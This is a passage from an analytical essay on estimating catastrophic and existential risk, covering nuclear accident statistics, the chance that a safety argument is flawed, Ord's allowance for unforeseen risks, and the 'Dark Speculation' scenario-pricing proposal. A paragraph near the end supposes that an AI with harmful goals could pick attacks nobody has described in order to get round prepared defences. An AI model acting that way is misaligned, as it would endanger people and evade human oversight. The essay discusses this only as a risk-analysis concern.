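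The comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a different Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once leaves two accidents, compared with the 0.5 to 0.75 that the study's rate would have predicted. If that rate were correct, two or more accidents would happen by chance 9% to 17% of the time. The estimate was probably too low, but there were too few accidents to tell by how much.

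Estimates of damage were less accurate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* also compares the costs simulated in risk assessments with those of 99 recorded nuclear events, and finds that the simulations underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Historical records can mislead too, because a single accident can outweigh all the others. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage since 1946 from the 174 accidents studied in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). A total calculated in 2010 would have been less than half the total a few years later.

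Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) that the usual calculations are biased towards low figures because they can't represent how a reactor's protections depend on the events that test them. At Fukushima, for example, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the separate chances of losing outside power and losing the generators makes the combination look far too rare, as it does for two pumps that share a power supply.

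An analyst could have listed earthquakes, floods and generator failures and still missed most of the risk by leaving out a connection between them. A list of 20 hazards contains 190 pairs, and nobody writes a scenario for each pair. Liu and colleagues' worry about assessing one hazard at a time therefore applies even to a complete list of hazards.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A missing accident is one of several ways a risk estimate can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat them all together. A safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has really given the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

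P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term.

One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance of serious error. Ord and colleagues cite research on medical journals that estimated a retraction rate of 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide errors into three kinds. First, the underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity. Second, the theory may be right but the model of the particular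 case too narrow. In 1954 an American bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Third, someone may miscalculate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

One example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and one paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The paper's argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more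 than a million times the risk the paper had calculated.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. They argued that the Earth's survival was weak evidence of safety because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw, though Thomas's reply to the same reasoning about extinction seems to count against it. Either way, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, under one in a trillion a year, so the safety case's conclusion could still be true even if its argument was flawed.

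The result therefore depends heavily on P(X, given not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. It should be the probability someone would assign to the disaster if nobody had made the argument. If that is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls from one in a million to two in a billion, barely above the report's own figure. The formula shows which question the report left unanswered, but anyone using the formula still has to answer it.

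Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. They agree that it could if the estimate were high, but when an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal. They calculate that even a reader who thinks they are 90% likely to be mistaken should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

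Adding a second, independent argument lowers the figure much more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed for unrelated reasons, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total in the example drops to about two in a billion. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took this approach for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and that if such black holes could grow quickly, they would already have destroyed stars. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has also spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument people could make about the matter is reliable enough to support such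 a figure.

The correction is much smaller for risks that an argument already puts at several per cent. Carlsmith's estimate for AI is 5%. If there is a 30% chance that his argument is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is 3.8%. If the risk in that case is 20%, the total is 9.5%. The possibility of a flawed argument should raise the safety report's estimate, but it should lower the estimate of a person who finds AI catastrophe almost certain.

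### Putting a number on the unforeseen

Some estimators give the unlisted risk its own entry. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He attributes 1 in 30 to "unforeseen" dangers of human origin, as much as he gives to engineered pandemics and over 30 times what he gives to nuclear war, and a separate 1 in 50 to "other" dangers from human activity. Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that even this implies too much precision, and that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may remain appropriate however much research people do.

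History offers some support for assigning a large probability to unlisted risks. Someone listing the threats to humanity in 1920 would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and probably AI, which together make up most of Ord's total. If this century produces as many new dangers as the last one did, today's list leaves out much of the risk. But the size of that omission depends on the probabilities assigned to the listed risks. The dangers missing from the 1920 list add up to a large figure mainly because Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10. A reader who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would infer a much smaller probability for unlisted risks.

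More recent lists have held up better. Bostrom's 2002 list included badly programmed superintelligence, engineered diseases and nuclear war, so it covered the largest named risks in Ord's book 18 years before the book came out. That suggests either that researchers had found the main dangers by then or that they have mostly drawn on one another's work since. An unforeseen danger also has less time to do harm, because someone has to create or discover it and it then has to cause a catastrophe, all within the hundred years.

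Neither argument is nearly precise enough to justify a figure of 1 in 30. A range from about 0.1% to 10% would be easier to defend. Including a rough estimate is still better than leaving the entry blank, because a blank amounts to an estimate of zero, and people who work from an incomplete list tend to underestimate the probability of whatever is missing. The entry also strengthens the case for funding food reserves and refuges, which would help survivors of many disasters, including some that nobody has described, whereas a vaccine stockpile is useful against only one listed danger.

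### Dark speculation

Ord's allowance for everything unforeseen is a single guess. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead to keep identifying unforeseen events and to put a price on each. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. People who estimate risk from the past alone ignore the last two groups. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

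Two groups split the work. An agency, which could be a government office, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who set prices for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, they update their figures for events that really happen. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the story and the result, and starts another.

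Separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters is meant to keep fear from distorting the estimates. Someone who has spent a month writing about a disaster may come to think it likely, while underwriters who had no part in the writing are free to say that it almost never happens. In Mellers and colleagues' forecasting tournament, probability training improved forecasts more than scenario training did, which gives some indirect support for this separation.

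Carpenter and colleagues call the combined figure the "process-knowable risk estimate". For losses from sudden events, it comes to

expected yearly loss = f₁ × L₁ + f₂ × L₂,

where f₁ and L₁ are the yearly frequency and average cost of events that have happened, and f₂ and L₂ are the underwriters' figures for imagined ones. With several kinds of event, the analyst adds up the products for each kind.

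Suppose a kind of accident has happened once every ten years at a cost of $2 billion, which is $200 million a year. The underwriters judge that an imagined disaster would occur once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, which adds $500 million a year. The estimate is then $700 million. An analyst who relies on history alone gets $200 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the possibility that such an analyst notices part of the imagined risk anyway, and call that part π. The analyst then falls short of the combined estimate by

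(1 − π) × f₂ × L₂.

If π is 20%, the shortfall is $400 million. The historical analyst also underestimates the range of possible losses, because the rare, expensive events are missing from the data. If such analysts improve with time, the advantage of writing stories is greatest in the early rounds.

### The insurance precedent

The US government already runs an exercise like this. Under a terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury sends insurers descriptions of hypothetical attacks and asks what they would have to pay. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium goes off at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. A light wind carries the contamination about 10 kilometres north-east. The insurers have to estimate property damage, lost business and compensation for injured workers within that area.

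The precedent applies to only half of the proposal, because the Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses but not probabilities. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected part of Atlanta, but it has no comparable record for estimating how often terrorists will attack with caesium. The frequency of AI disasters would be even harder to estimate.

As with *AI 2027*, the exact story will almost certainly not happen, so the underwriters have to price the class of attacks it represents. The agency then has to make sure that no two classes overlap. Carpenter and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty when they ask which details of a story are enough to judge its likely severity and frequency, but they leave the question open.

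### Does each story shrink the unknown?

The calculation above measures the historical analyst's error against the combined estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the underwriters greatly overestimate the disaster's probability, the historical analyst can be closer to the truth. Suppose the imagined disaster happens once in 20,000 years instead of once in 200. It then adds only $5 million a year, and the true total is $205 million. The historical analyst's estimate is $5 million too low, while the combined estimate is $495 million too high.

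Carpenter and colleagues show that if the underwriters share the writers' alarm, the process can lead a regulator to block a technology that someone relying on history would have allowed. Separating the two groups protects against this if the underwriters stay calm, but they assume that calm without explaining it. Underwriters still have to read the story, and the experiments by Carroll and by Tversky and Kahneman suggest that reading it will raise their figures. The agency could check for this by asking a second group to estimate the risk of the same outcome from a one-line description.

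The model's central assumption is that every round permanently moves something out of the unimagined group. This holds only if the new story is possible, it differs from earlier ones and people remember it. A story about an impossible disaster, or a tenth variation on a power cut, adds to the imagined group without shrinking the unimagined one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that writers may be drawn to events like those they already know, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios.

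Even when every scenario is new and possible, the number of scenarios described can be a misleading measure of progress. If 100 catastrophic scenarios remain undescribed, one with a probability of 2% and the others with 0.01% each, their probabilities add up to about 3%. A team that describes 50 of the less likely scenarios halves the number left undescribed but reduces the unlisted risk by only about a sixth.

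New technology also adds routes. If 100 are undescribed today, and each year writers describe five and inventors create eight, the number undescribed will grow to 130 in ten years. Carpenter and colleagues allow that new categories of risk may keep appearing, so speculation might never reach a natural end. Speculation would still be worth doing, since without it 180 routes would be undescribed after ten years.

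Unlike an earthquake, an AI with harmful goals might avoid the attacks that people have described and prepared for, and choose one they haven't. Carpenter and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest keeping some stories secret from AI systems. Secrecy would conflict with their plan to publish each story and their hope that firms and governments will all learn from the same collection. If secrecy fails, describing an attack makes it less likely but makes the attacks nobody has described more likely.

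The combined estimate leaves out scenarios nobody has imagined, so at best it gives a better lower bound. It may also make people complacent. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who knows how many stories the team has written may underestimate what remains, while one who has written none might at least suspect that much is missing. A total for existential risk would have to include an allowance like Ord's.

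Insurance also fits existential catastrophe poorly. Underwriters learn to set prices from the claims they pay, and human extinction would leave no claims to learn from. Insurance mathematics also requires the expected loss to be finite, but some people regard the loss of humanity's whole future as so large that a single extinction scenario with any probability at all would outweigh every other scenario. Carpenter and colleagues caution against basing strict regulation on one imagined end of the world, but don't say how to value such an outcome.

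Deciding when to stop raises the original problem again. In the model, the agency should continue as long as the next story is worth more than it costs, but that worth depends on what the writers have not yet imagined. The best available guide would come from fields such as cyberattacks or power failures, where losses occur every year. An agency could record the share of each year's losses caused by events that none of its stories had covered. If that share stayed near 5%, the stories would be close to complete for that field, whereas a share that stayed near 50% would mean they were missing the events behind about half the losses.
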